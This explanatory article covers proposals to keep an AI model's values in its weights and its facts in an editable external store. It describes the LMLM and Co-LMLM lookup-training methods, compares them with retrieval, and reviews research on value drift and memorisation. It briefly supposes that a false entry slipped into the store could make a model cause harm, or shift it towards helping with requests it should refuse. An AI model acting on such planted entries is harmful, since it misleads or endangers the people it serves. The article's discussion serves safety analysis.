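# Keeping an AI model's values in its weights and its factual knowledge in external memory

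## What does it mean to keep values in the weights and facts in an external memory?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while people use the model. Without outside help, the model relies on these weights for everything it can do, including its knowledge of grammar and of Napoleon's date of birth, its habit of checking a sum twice, and its tendency to refuse when someone asks how to poison a neighbour.

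Some researchers and executives want to break up this bundle. In their designs, a small trained model, the core, reads, reasons and decides, while the facts sit in an external store that people can edit without retraining the core. In the AI safety version, the core would also hold the system's values, meaning its stable dispositions about what to pursue, refuse and trade off, as shown in its behaviour across situations. A hospital could then correct the facts every month without changing the values that developers trained into the system.

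### How facts and values end up in the same weights

Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the network works through trillions of words, mostly from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts its weights so that it predicts each next word a little better. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that this phase does two unrelated things. The network picks up knowledge, and it also becomes intelligent, because learning to predict text builds small internal procedures for completing patterns and solving problems. The training objective is the same for both. Completing "Napoleon was born in" requires memory and completing the last line of a proof requires following the argument, but training on either adjusts the same weights.

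Facts stored in a model's weights are hard to maintain. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* that a network has to be trained on a fact many times before it recalls it reliably, and that the fact is then hard to remove. Because facts and language skill are spread over the same weights, an engineer has trouble checking or correcting a single fact without disturbing something else.

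Post-training is much shorter than pretraining. Developers show the network example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then often train it on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other (preference optimisation). Karpathy recalled being surprised that a little fine-tuning turns a text-completer into an assistant and leaves its knowledge in place. Developers also usually introduce the assistant's identity and values at this stage, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes.

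Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked that process through the training run. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics that call for a judgement, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and filtered out factual ones, such as what the current immigration rate is. Another model, GPT-4o, sorted the answers into support, neutral and oppose. When a small Llama 3 model was fine-tuned on real conversations between people and a chatbot, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of the run. The same starting network, fine-tuned on synthetic task instructions, moved 0.15 towards support and only 0.01 towards neutrality. The researchers report that later preference optimisation on a standard dataset changed little, but on climate change one of the three methods raised the probability of a supportive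 answer by 0.27.

Bhatia and colleagues also ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and found that fine-tuning did not lower scores. Two models can therefore start with the same facts and end up with different stances. A system with an external store needs its stances to hold when the facts change, which would require a separate experiment to test.

Fine-tuning data can affect a model's values more strongly than its makers intended. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed survey answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in eleven proportions and trained models on each mixture. On questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the better-represented group than the mixture did, and some of this lean carried over to other questions. When the models reasoned before answering, the exaggeration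 mostly disappeared, but the lean remained. The preferences also passed to smaller models through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, even when the training material contained no opinion questions. Karpathy expects distillation to produce a small core, which could therefore inherit leanings that nobody chose to give it.

Pre-training also shapes a model's values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four variants of a model that received identical post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Models whose pre-training had included favourable writing about AI stayed better aligned than the baselines. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns of network activity corresponding to character traits, extracted before any post-training, still steer the finished assistant. *The Persona Selection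 Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a developer who rebuilds pre-training to keep facts out of the weights is also rebuilding the stage at which the model's values begin to form.

### Reading a fact instead of recalling it

A model can use a fact it does not recall if the fact is in its context, the text it can read while answering. Karpathy compares knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the context to working memory. A model asked about a book will get things roughly right, but its answers improve a good deal when the user pastes in the chapter.

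Patel compared the storage a model has for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data with the storage it uses for each token in its context. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the version with 70 billion weights can store about 0.07 bits per training token. A token in the context takes up about 320 kilobytes of the model's temporary state, roughly 35 million times as much. These figures exaggerate the gap because they measure storage, not usable information, but they make it less surprising that a model quotes well from a page in its context and badly from memory.

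Many products already use external memory through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and places them in the context before the model answers. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, distinguishes memory in the weights, working memory in the context and explicit memory in an outside store, and likens the model to a processor that draws on separate storage. *Co-LMLM* (2026) observes that ordinary RAG leaves the knowledge in the weights largely intact, so the system holds two versions of many facts, and they can disagree. More ambitious designs try to keep the facts out of the weights, for example by not rewarding the model for memorising them during pre-training.

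### A medical assistant with a replaceable table

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant of this kind. Its external memory is a table of drug interactions that the pharmacy replaces every month. An 81-year-old patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether she can also take a newly approved antibiotic.

1. Her question goes into the context, together with her age and her list of medicines.
2. The core writes a lookup, a single request for a fact: this blood thinner, interaction with this antibiotic.
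3. Ordinary software searches the table and returns the entry, say "raises the risk of serious bleeding". The entry joins the context as text.
4. The core reasons from it. Older patients bleed more easily, and another antibiotic might treat the same infection.
5. The core decides what to do: warn her, name the alternative and send her to her doctor before she takes anything.

Next month's table may have a different entry because a larger trial found no added bleeding. The assistant's advice should then change, even though the core's weights are the same. Its disposition should not change, so it should still put her safety ahead of a quick answer and admit when the table has no entry. Someone who wanted to make a relative bleed could ask for the same row, and the core's values would then determine whether the assistant helped.

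The fourth step used a fact that was not in the table, that older patients bleed more easily. Zhao and colleagues, whose system follows much the same sequence, design their model to keep this kind of general knowledge in its weights. Their example is a sentence about Napoleon's birth. The weights hold the common knowledge that he had a mother who gave birth to him in some place on some date, because it helps with many other sentences. The date, the town and the mother's name are specific, so they go in an external store of 54.6 million such items drawn from Wikipedia, each recorded as an entity, a relation and a value. When the model needs one, it produces a special marker and a query. Software then finds the closest match and adds the value to the context, and the model continues writing. "Facts in an external memory" therefore means specific facts, while much general knowledge stays in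 the weights with the reasoning and possibly the values.

An external memory can store facts in a form that people can't read. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a design in which short sequences of words call up learned lists of numbers from a separate memory. It changes a fact by rewriting those numbers and leaves the main network unchanged. An operator could update the medical assistant this way too, but a pharmacist could not proofread the result.

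### Who proposed it, and why

The best-known statement came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at the Snowflake Summit on 2 June 2025. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) quotes him at length. His "platonic ideal" was a very tiny model with superhuman reasoning, extreme speed, a context of a trillion tokens and access to every tool imaginable. Whether the model itself contained the relevant knowledge would hardly matter. He called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous" because they make slow, expensive and "very broken" ones. He added that OpenAI was not about to ship such a model, which Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* also reports. Altman was describing a reasoning engine fed with the whole context of a business or a person's life, rather than a curated store of facts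 that someone corrects and approves.

Karpathy had raised the idea earlier. In a July 2024 post that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, he wrote that demonstrations of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in the training data. Models would have to grow before they could shrink, because it would take large models to rewrite that data into a better form. In a post of 27 June 2025, which Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* summarises, he described the goal, which he calls a "cognitive core", as a model with a few billion weights that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for capability and runs all the time on every personal computer. In the October interview he said he thinks models rely too much on memory and do badly when a task departs from what the internet contains. He wants them to have less memory, so that they have to look things up, though he would leave in some basic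 curriculum. Karpathy has since joined Anthropic's pre-training team, where, according to Buntz (2026), in *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy*, he is to use Claude models to speed up pre-training research.

Between Altman's talk and Karpathy's post, an essay called *A Technique of Pure Reason* appeared on the forum LessWrong. Its author had not seen the talk but proposed nearly the same design, a "pure reasoner" that is strong on inference but weak on knowledge and relies on tools and retrieval for what it doesn't know. The essay identifies the main obstacle, that nobody knew how to train a capable model without also making it memorise a great deal. More recently, *HRM-Text* (2026) cited a compact model's strong reasoning scores as a reason to build systems that separate the reasoning core from factual storage, but it did not build the storage.

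Cost and capability drive most of this. Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, gives the homeliest version of the cost argument: a model that has to find the most important email in an inbox should not be multiplying its way through the weights that encode the kings of England. (He doubts, all the same, that reasoning will come apart cleanly from the facts it works on.)

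Three other motives matter more for safety. An operator can update the system's knowledge by changing an entry instead of retraining the model. Deleting entries allows unlearning, which means making a system behave as if it had never been given certain information. Auditing is also easier, because a person can read what the store contains and which entries the core retrieved before it answered.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

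These proposals all focus on moving facts out of the weights and barely address where values should go. Karpathy's list of what the core retains includes algorithms for thought, the idea of an experiment and the "cognitive glue" of acting, but does not mention values. Zhao and colleagues tested language understanding, factual precision and forgetting, none of which measures values. *A Technique of Pure Reason* does discuss safety, but expects the approach to help with AI control (containing a model whose aims may be bad) rather than alignment (giving it good aims), because people could see which facts the model was using. So values stay in the weights mostly by default, as part of whatever remains once the facts are removed. The architecture does not guarantee that they stay there, since an operator could write rules of conduct into the external memory as easily as facts about drug interactions.

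The case for the split as a safety measure rests on three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others. The first is that facts can be moved out of the weights, so that a core with few specific facts still reads and reasons well and relies on the external store rather than on residual knowledge. Residual knowledge is the facts that stayed in the weights although they were meant to be stored only externally. Most of the experiments address this first claim, which is about engineering.

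Another is that values stay the same when the facts change. In the hospital, the assistant would weigh risk, honesty and the patient's wishes in the same way under the March table and the April table, even where its advice differs. A core could pass every test of factual updating and still have values that shift with the facts, for instance if certain entries made it more willing to help with something it should refuse.

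The last claim, that the result is safer, does not follow from the other two. Stable values may be bad, and a core that cares too little about patients would still care too little after every table update, while better facts would make it more effective. Even a core with excellent values would do harm if someone slipped a false entry into the April table.

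## How can a model be trained to look facts up instead of memorising them?

Researchers were attaching external stores to language models well before anyone tried to keep facts out of the weights. In 2020 Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues introduced kNN-LM, which adds a store to a trained model without retraining it. For every position in a body of text, the store holds the preceding context and the word that came next. When the model has to continue "Napoleon was born in", software finds the most similar stored contexts and combines the words that followed them with the model's own prediction.

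RETRO (Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) added the store during pre-training. While the network learns to predict text, it also reads passages that software fetches from a collection of trillions of tokens. Sewon Min and colleagues designed SILO (2023) to reduce legal risk. They trained its weights only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put riskier material, such as copyrighted books, in a store that the model consults only after training. If a publisher objected, the developers could remove the book from the store.

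All three systems still train the network to predict every word of its training text, including the facts. SILO keeps certain documents out of the weights, but its model can still memorise any name or date in the documents it trains on. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, credit RETRO and similar systems with reducing memorisation, but this reduction was a side effect. Ordinary RAG changes even less, because it supplies documents to a model that has already learned its own version of many of the facts.

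Zhao and colleagues changed the training objective. Their 2026 paper is the final version of the one behind the Napoleon example in the previous section. In the title, they changed the system's name from "Large Memory Language Model" to "Limited Memory Language Model" (LMLM).

### Writing lookups into the training text

LMLM treats a fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and the value they jointly identify. For example, before training, an annotating model inserts a lookup just before "Ajaccio" in the sentence "Napoleon was born in Ajaccio." The lookup contains the entity (Napoleon), the relation (birthplace) and the value (Ajaccio), separated by special markers. The original sentence then continues, so "Ajaccio" appears twice in a row, first as the result of the lookup and then as ordinary text. The researchers built the database from these same annotations, each of which supplies a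 row.

The models train on roughly three billion tokens of Wikipedia, which is too much to annotate by hand. The researchers had GPT-4o annotate a small sample, then used that sample to train a cheaper model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to annotate the rest.

GPT-4o read each passage as a whole when annotating it, so it sometimes wrote a lookup that relied on words later in the text. A language model writes from left to right and could not have produced that lookup at that point. To remove these lookups, the researchers briefly trained another copy of Llama on the annotations and measured how improbable the entity and relation in each lookup were under that model. They discarded the most improbable tenth, which also removed lookups that were malformed or overly specific.

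### Leaving the answer out of the objective

In ordinary pre-training, every token adds a penalty to the objective, and the penalty is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. LMLM multiplies each penalty by a switch, m:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it, given all the tokens before it. The switch mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a returned value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. This is called loss masking, and it applies to the Napoleon sentence as follows.

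| Piece of the annotated sentence | Counts in the objective? | Who writes it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born in" | Yes | The model |
| Marker that opens a lookup | Yes | The model |
| "Napoleon", a separator, "Birthplace" | Yes | The model |
| Marker that requests the value | Yes | The model |
| "Ajaccio", as the returned value | No | The software |
| Marker that closes the lookup | No | The software |
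| "Ajaccio", as part of the sentence | Yes | The model |

Without the mask, training would reward the model for producing the town from memory straight after its query. The mask removes that reward. Training still rewards the model for predicting "Ajaccio" in the sentence itself, but by then the word is a few tokens back in its context, and copying it is much easier than recalling it. The model is also trained to predict the opening marker and the query, so it learns when to look something up and what to look up.

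To check that the mask works, Zhao and colleagues trained models on invented facts about made-up authors and tracked the penalty on the value tokens. The penalty fell quickly under ordinary fine-tuning, a sign of memorisation, but stayed high throughout training under the masked objective. Accuracy also dropped sharply, though not to zero, when they switched the store off.

The mask removes a reward for memorising but doesn't penalise it. If an article on Corsica calls Ajaccio the emperor's birthplace and the annotator misses the phrase, the model learns the fact in the usual way. How much a model still memorises therefore depends heavily on how thorough the annotation is.

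### What happens during a lookup

When the model writes a query, software converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for the stored entry with the most similar vector. A query for Napoleon's "birthday" can therefore find the entry that the annotator labelled "birth date".

If nothing in the database reaches the similarity cut-off of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, the software returns the word "unknown". The researchers did not train the model to handle this. They also tried restricting the model to queries that exist in the database, but the largest model wrote less accurate biographies with this restriction.

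A lookup that returns the wrong match can be worse than one that returns nothing. In one sample output, a biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, the model queried the database for the year he joined his club. The database returned the name of the club, and the model wrote "2013". A later query for the manager who had made him a regular player returned "Japan national team", and the model wrote "Shinji Ono". Both times, the database returned the wrong kind of fact and the model made up an answer.

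Zhao and colleagues inspected 50 lookups from a sentence-completion test and found that 64% matched exactly. Most of the rest failed because the sentence gave too little context to form a good query (18%) or because the database had no such entry (10%).

### What LMLM gained, and at what price

The researchers trained four models from scratch for eight passes over the Wikipedia text. The models had between 124 million and 382 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. For each one, the researchers also trained an ordinary model with the same architecture and text but no lookups.

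One measure of success is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On held-out Wikipedia text, the 382-million-weight LMLM scored 6.3 and its twin 7.7. LMLM would have scored 5.2 with perfect lookups. The average improvement across the four sizes was 1.98. The test slightly favours LMLM, because the software forced lookups where the annotator had put them and the model only had to write the queries.

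The gains in factual accuracy were larger. FactScore is the percentage of individual claims in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. At 382 million weights, it rose from 14.0 for the twin to 31.9 for LMLM. On the version of PopQA that asks about things whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 100 views a month, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 50.8%. On T-REx, where the model completes a statement such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", the gain was smaller, from 52.0% to 58.1%.

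Zhao and colleagues compare this with Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times as large and scored 34.0, 29.2% and 60.5% on the same three tests. The small model with a database came close to the large one on two tests and was far ahead on obscure facts, which a model that relies on memory has had few chances to learn. But LMLM's FactScore of 31.9 means that about two thirds of the claims in its biographies had no support. The researchers also helped LMLM by raising the probability of the lookup markers in the biography test and by forcing a lookup at the blank in T-REx. These results show how much the database can help when the model consults it, but they are weaker evidence of whether the model consults it reliably without that help.

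Some facts are more worth moving to the database than others. To rank them, the researchers briefly trained an LMLM and an ordinary model and compared how well each predicted the words after every lookup. The gap was large for the name of Elsa van Dien's thesis supervisor. It was close to zero for the prefecture containing Kagoshima District, Kagoshima, which is easy to guess from the name. They then trained models with only the highest-ranked facts in the database. FactScore was 10.1 with no facts moved, 26.1 with half of them and 30.6 with all of them. Most of the benefit came from the half that was hardest to memorise, but moving the easier facts did no visible harm.

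Annotating the corpus took about 1.5 times as much computation as pre-training the ordinary twin, though it only has to be done once. Pre-training the LMLM took 1.7 times as much as pre-training the twin because the lookups make the text longer, and the finished model took 2.2 times as long per token. The twins were matched on text, not computation, so the experiment does not show how well a larger ordinary model would have done with the same amount of computation.

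### Searching with a hidden state

The triplet format suits facts like "Napoleon, birthplace, Ajaccio" but not the reason a general lost a battle. *Co-LMLM*, a July 2026 paper by several of the same researchers, replaces triplets with short pieces of free text. The model also no longer writes its queries in words.

Training again starts with annotation. Gemini 3.1 Pro annotated 60,000 documents, and the researchers used these to train two small models to annotate the rest. One finds the stretches of text that state a fact. A sample output in lil-lab's *CoLMLM Fact Span Annotator*, a page from the group that released the system, consists of "Warsaw", "1867" and "two Nobel Prizes". The other model writes a question for each fact, such as "Where was Napoleon born?", and rewords the answer slightly. The rewording matters because the main model will usually retrieve the answer from a different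 document, where the phrasing won't match the sentence the model is writing.

The instructions to Gemini also determine what should stay in the weights, because Gemini was to mark facts that someone might type into a search engine and skip what any educated adult knows. For example, the year of the Battle of Gettysburg goes into the external store, but the fact that Paris is the capital of France is supposed to stay in the weights.

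With these annotations in place, the Napoleon sentence works like this:

1. The model writes "Napoleon was born in" and then a FACT token, which signals that it needs something from the store.
2. At that token the network has a hidden state, the list of numbers from which it would normally predict the next word. The hidden state reflects everything in the context so far, and the system uses it directly as the query.
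3. Software searches the store, where each entry pairs a vector with a short piece of text, and returns the text of the closest match, perhaps "Ajaccio, Corsica".
4. The returned text goes into the context between the FACT token and a closing marker, and the model writes "Ajaccio" in its own sentence.

Nothing in ordinary pre-training would make the hidden state useful as a search query, so the model has to learn that at the same time as it learns to write. The objective has two parts:

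L = L_NTP + λ L_CL, with λ = 0.25

L_NTP is the usual next-token penalty with loss masking. It omits the text that the store returns, so the model has no incentive to memorise it, but it includes the copy in the model's own sentence. L_CL is a contrastive term, meaning that it trains the model by comparing a right match with wrong ones. Let q be the hidden state at the FACT token, k⁺ the vector of the question that belongs to this fact, and k₁ to kₙ the vectors of all the questions in the comparison, including the right one. In its standard form the term is

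L_CL = −log [ exp(s(q, k⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, kⱼ)/τ) ]

where s measures how similar two vectors are. The fraction is close to 1 when q is much more similar to its own question than to any other, and the penalty is then close to zero. Training therefore pulls the hidden state after "Napoleon was born in" towards "Where was Napoleon born?" and pushes it away from "Where was Josephine born?" The temperature τ is 0.07. A value that low makes near misses count for much more than questions about something else entirely. The weight λ gives this search training a quarter of the influence it would have at full strength.

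Using the hidden state as the query is faster and more accurate than writing one out. The researchers built a variant that writes a question before each search, and forming the query took about 29 milliseconds instead of 2. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 deliberately difficult factual questions, the variant answered 7.5% correctly, compared with 21.7% for Co-LMLM. However, nobody can read a hidden-state query, which is a drawback for auditing.

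Co-LMLM also handles a failed search differently. When no entry reaches the similarity cut-off, set at 0.7, the model answers from its weights. This keeps it useful when the store has gaps, but users get no signal that an answer came from knowledge left in the weights instead of the store.

### How well Co-LMLM answers questions

The models have 135 million or 360 million weights. One set was trained only on Wikipedia, in repeated passes totalling roughly 52 billion tokens. Another 360-million-weight model was trained on a little under 100 billion tokens from a mixture of Wikipedia and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The store built from Wikipedia has about 240 million entries, more than four times as many as LMLM's database. Adding the web pages brings the total to 2.2 billion. Users of the released model download the store separately, according to lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW*.

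On articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, perplexity at the smaller size fell from 14.4 for the ordinary model to 11.8 for the model that looks facts up. At the larger size, it fell from 14.0 to 10.5. These figures leave out the loss from predicting where to place a FACT token. The researchers also calculated a worst case that includes this loss, and the models ranked in the same order.

The choice of store mattered a good deal on held-out web pages. The model did poorly with only the Wikipedia entries, but with all 2.2 billion entries it reached a lower perplexity than SmolLM2-360M, a model of the same size that had trained on about four trillion tokens, over 40 times as much text as this model. On the Wikipedia articles, the extra two billion entries could not help much, but they hardly hurt either. A larger store gives the search more chances to retrieve the wrong entry, so this result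 is encouraging for using one large store for many purposes.

On SimpleQA Verified, the ordinary 360-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia answered 0.3% of the questions correctly, while Co-LMLM answered 21.2%. At the same size, Co-LMLM also raised FactScore from 10.0 to 34.2 and accuracy on PopQA from 16.2% to 46.5%.

The model that also trained on web pages scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified. According to the benchmark's public leaderboard, that is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, two commercial models from 2024 and 2025. The comparison is uneven because the benchmark is meant to measure what a model holds in its weights, and Co-LMLM was allowed to look things up. The result shows that a very small model can find and use an obscure fact, but a fairer comparison would be with a commercial model that has a search engine.

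The store also helps much less with some kinds of question than with others. On T-REx, the gain at 360 million weights was 1.1 points, about the size of the margin of error. LMLM, which the researchers rebuilt with better annotations for this comparison, scored exactly the same there. On TriviaQA, whose questions cover better-known things, a SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion weights answered 45.1% correctly from memory, against 36.9% for the best Co-LMLM. The same SmolLM2 scored only 2.1% on SimpleQA Verified. A larger model trained on more text can learn the popular facts, so the store is useful mainly for the rare ones.

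Co-LMLM's errors usually come from its search. The researchers examined the web-trained model's answers to 100 PopQA questions, 45 of which were wrong. In 32 of those cases, the model searched at the right moment but retrieved the wrong text. Some of these questions were too ambiguous to answer reliably. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, the model named Bob Woodward, but at least five books have that title and the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. In 12 cases the model never searched for the fact it needed, and in one it had the right answer in its context but didn't use it.

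Forcing the model to search before every answer raised its score on SimpleQA Verified from 21.7% to 27.6%, so the model often doesn't search when it should. But across the whole PopQA set, forced searches also made 63 correct answers wrong while correcting 101 others.

Annotation mistakes also limit both accuracy and separation. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check 790 annotations in 25 Wikipedia articles. It judged 76% of them fully correct and found that the annotator had missed 19 of 723 facts. A missed fact stays in the ordinary text, where the model can memorise it. Some of the questions also contained information from later in the document, which the researchers say puts facts into the weights. Few facts get through this way on each page, but they add up because the web corpus is tens of billions of tokens long.

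Moving facts out did not noticeably damage the models' grasp of language, as far as models this small can show. Averaged over five tests of commonsense and simple science, the web-trained Co-LMLM scored 55.1% and its twin 55.0%. The larger Wikipedia model scored slightly lower than its twin, at 40.6% against 41.8%. Guessing would give 30.7%, so the Wikipedia models are not far above chance, and tests on which both twins do badly could easily miss damage. The equivalent scores for LMLM and its twin were 37.8% and 37.7%, even closer to chance.

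### Ordinary retrieval sometimes wins

For a developer who only wants accurate answers, adding RAG to an existing model is much simpler. Both research teams compared their methods with this option. For each question, software searched Wikipedia by keyword and gave the model the four best passages, each about 100 words long.

*Co-LMLM* reports the better-controlled version of the test, because the ordinary model it used for comparison had the same size and training text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 360-million-weight models trained on web pages and Wikipedia.

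| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 50.5 |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 86.4 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

RAG scores higher than Co-LMLM on TriviaQA, and more than 30 points higher on T-REx. Zhao and colleagues also found that a model with RAG beat LMLM on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%), but LMLM scored higher on PopQA (52.0% against 37.5%) and FactScore (23.9 against 20.1). Their comparison is rougher, because the model with RAG was an off-the-shelf GPT-2 that had not been trained on the same Wikipedia text as LMLM.

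They have a good explanation for T-REx. Its statements come word for word from Wikipedia, so a keyword search of Wikipedia often finds the exact sentence the model has to complete. That makes the benchmark unusually favourable to RAG. The explanation doesn't cover TriviaQA, where a few passages of context may give the model more information than one short piece of text.

RAG and a trained lookup also work together. Co-LMLM with RAG has the best score in every column, although on PopQA and T-REx it barely improves on the better of the two methods alone. SmolLM2-360M with RAG, a simpler system with the same number of weights but far more training, still did better on TriviaQA, with 52.2%.

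The RAG in these experiments was basic. It used keyword search, an old technique, and models this small often struggle to pick the relevant sentence out of several passages. A stronger search engine and a larger model would probably make RAG more accurate than it is in the table, but neither team tested this. The accuracy results alone therefore don't give a developer much reason to rebuild pre-training. Control over the model's answers is a better reason. With RAG, an operator can correct a document, but the model may still answer from memory. Training with masked lookups is meant to leave the model with less memorised knowledge to fall back on.

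### From small encyclopedic models to an assistant with values

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work at the size of a commercial assistant. The largest model that either team pre-trained has 382 million weights, and the researchers give limited computing power as the reason. Co-LMLM improved with more text and a larger store, but it is unknown whether these trends will continue. A much larger model can memorise a fact after seeing it fewer times, so the same leaks in annotation could leave more knowledge in its weights.

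The range of facts tested is also narrow. Nearly all the tests cover names, dates, places and occupations of the kind Wikipedia records. A drug interaction from the hospital's table would fit either system easily. A page of advice on when a doctor might reasonably accept the risk would not fit a triplet. Co-LMLM could store a phrase from it, but its tests have not covered that kind of knowledge.

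Neither team tested values. The pre-trained models only complete text and never went through post-training. Zhao and colleagues also added lookups to a post-trained Llama model with 1 billion weights, but they used it to study unlearning and did not check whether it still refused the same requests as before.

The annotation rules would probably leave most of the material that shapes values in the ordinary training text, because they mark searchable details and not arguments, judgements or how characters in a story treat each other.

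Post-training could disrupt the lookups. Co-LMLM searches with its own hidden states, and fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them. Training the model to be honest and careful may therefore slightly change the queries it sends, while the store was built to match the old ones. *Co-LMLM* names adapting the store after fine-tuning as an important unsolved problem. LMLM is less vulnerable because it writes its queries in words and a separate program matches them to the database, but fine-tuning could still change when it sends a query and how it phrases it.

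## How much factual knowledge does good reasoning need?

When Patel asked how large the core of an intelligent system would have to be, Karpathy guessed about a billion weights. He said the best models of 2025 had around a trillion but used most of that capacity for memory. He blamed the training data, because a random document from a pre-training set is usually junk and a network has to be very large to compress so much of it. He thought a much smaller network would do if larger models cleaned up the data first, as he had proposed in 2024. He would still teach the smaller network a basic curriculum, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason on its own.

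Goedecke doubts this for two reasons. First, people learn a technique from concrete examples and only later apply it more generally, so the examples may be "load-bearing", and a model that lost them might lose the technique too. Second, a small model may lack the broad concepts that a large one has. He cites interpretability research from Anthropic in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had patterns for broader concepts such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning needs broad concepts and a small network has no room for them, a small core will reason badly whatever it can look up.

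These doubts need different evidence, because a large core could hold few specific facts and a small one could hold many. Updating, deletion and auditing get easier only if the core holds few specific facts, whereas making the core small mainly saves money.

### What models take from their training examples

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which documents a model relies on when it reasons. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Removing a document and retraining the model to see how its answers change would take far too much compute, so they used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training. They estimated the influence of 5 million documents on the models' answers to 40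 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions.

The models relied on a different set of documents for each factual question. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. Answers to reasoning questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were elsewhere in the sample. Each document also had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. A document that helped with one reasoning problem usually helped with others of the same type. These documents often showed a procedure, such as code for calculating the slope of a line.

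So the models did need examples, but no single example had much influence. This suggests that a core with few facts could still reason well, at least in mathematics. The reasoning questions covered only two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, where the procedure is the same whatever the numbers are. In other subjects, the procedure can be harder to separate from the facts. A doctor's procedure for investigating chest pain, for example, consists largely of facts about what causes it.

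*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on ordinary language, code or mathematics went better when models were first trained on abstract, structured data meant to teach procedures. But the models were still trained on the ordinary data afterwards, so the experiment does not show that they could have done without it.

### Removing memorised text from a finished model

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) took a model that could already reason and removed part of its memory. Their main test model was OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights.

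Suppose an engineer nudges the weights slightly in one direction and measures how much worse the model predicts a large sample of text. If many kinds of text rely on that direction, the average error rises sharply. If only a few memorised passages rely on it, the average hardly moves. The researchers estimated this sensitivity, called curvature, for each component of a weight matrix as

Πᵢⱼ = λᵢ μⱼ

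where μⱼ is the strength of the activity entering the matrix along direction j, and λᵢ is the strength of the error signal at its output along direction i. They kept the components with the highest values until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They did this in three of the model's layers.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
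| Factual questions with a source in the context | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

A core with an external store would mostly read a fact and use it, as in the second row, where the edit did little damage. Among facts recalled from memory, the edit reduced accuracy most on rare ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on each country's largest city barely changed.

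The loss in arithmetic is more worrying. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and wrote down 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its plan was word for word the same as before the edit. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* compares this to people's reliance on memorised multiplication tables. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorised the sums themselves or whether exact calculation uses narrow machinery that the edit also removed. A calculator would fix this problem, but other skills may depend on the same kind of machinery and have no such replacement.

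The edited model also kept at least 74% of its recall, and it had learned to reason before any facts were removed. Even if a finished model can reason without much factual knowledge, Goedecke could still be right that a model needs that knowledge while it learns.

### A small model that read relatively little

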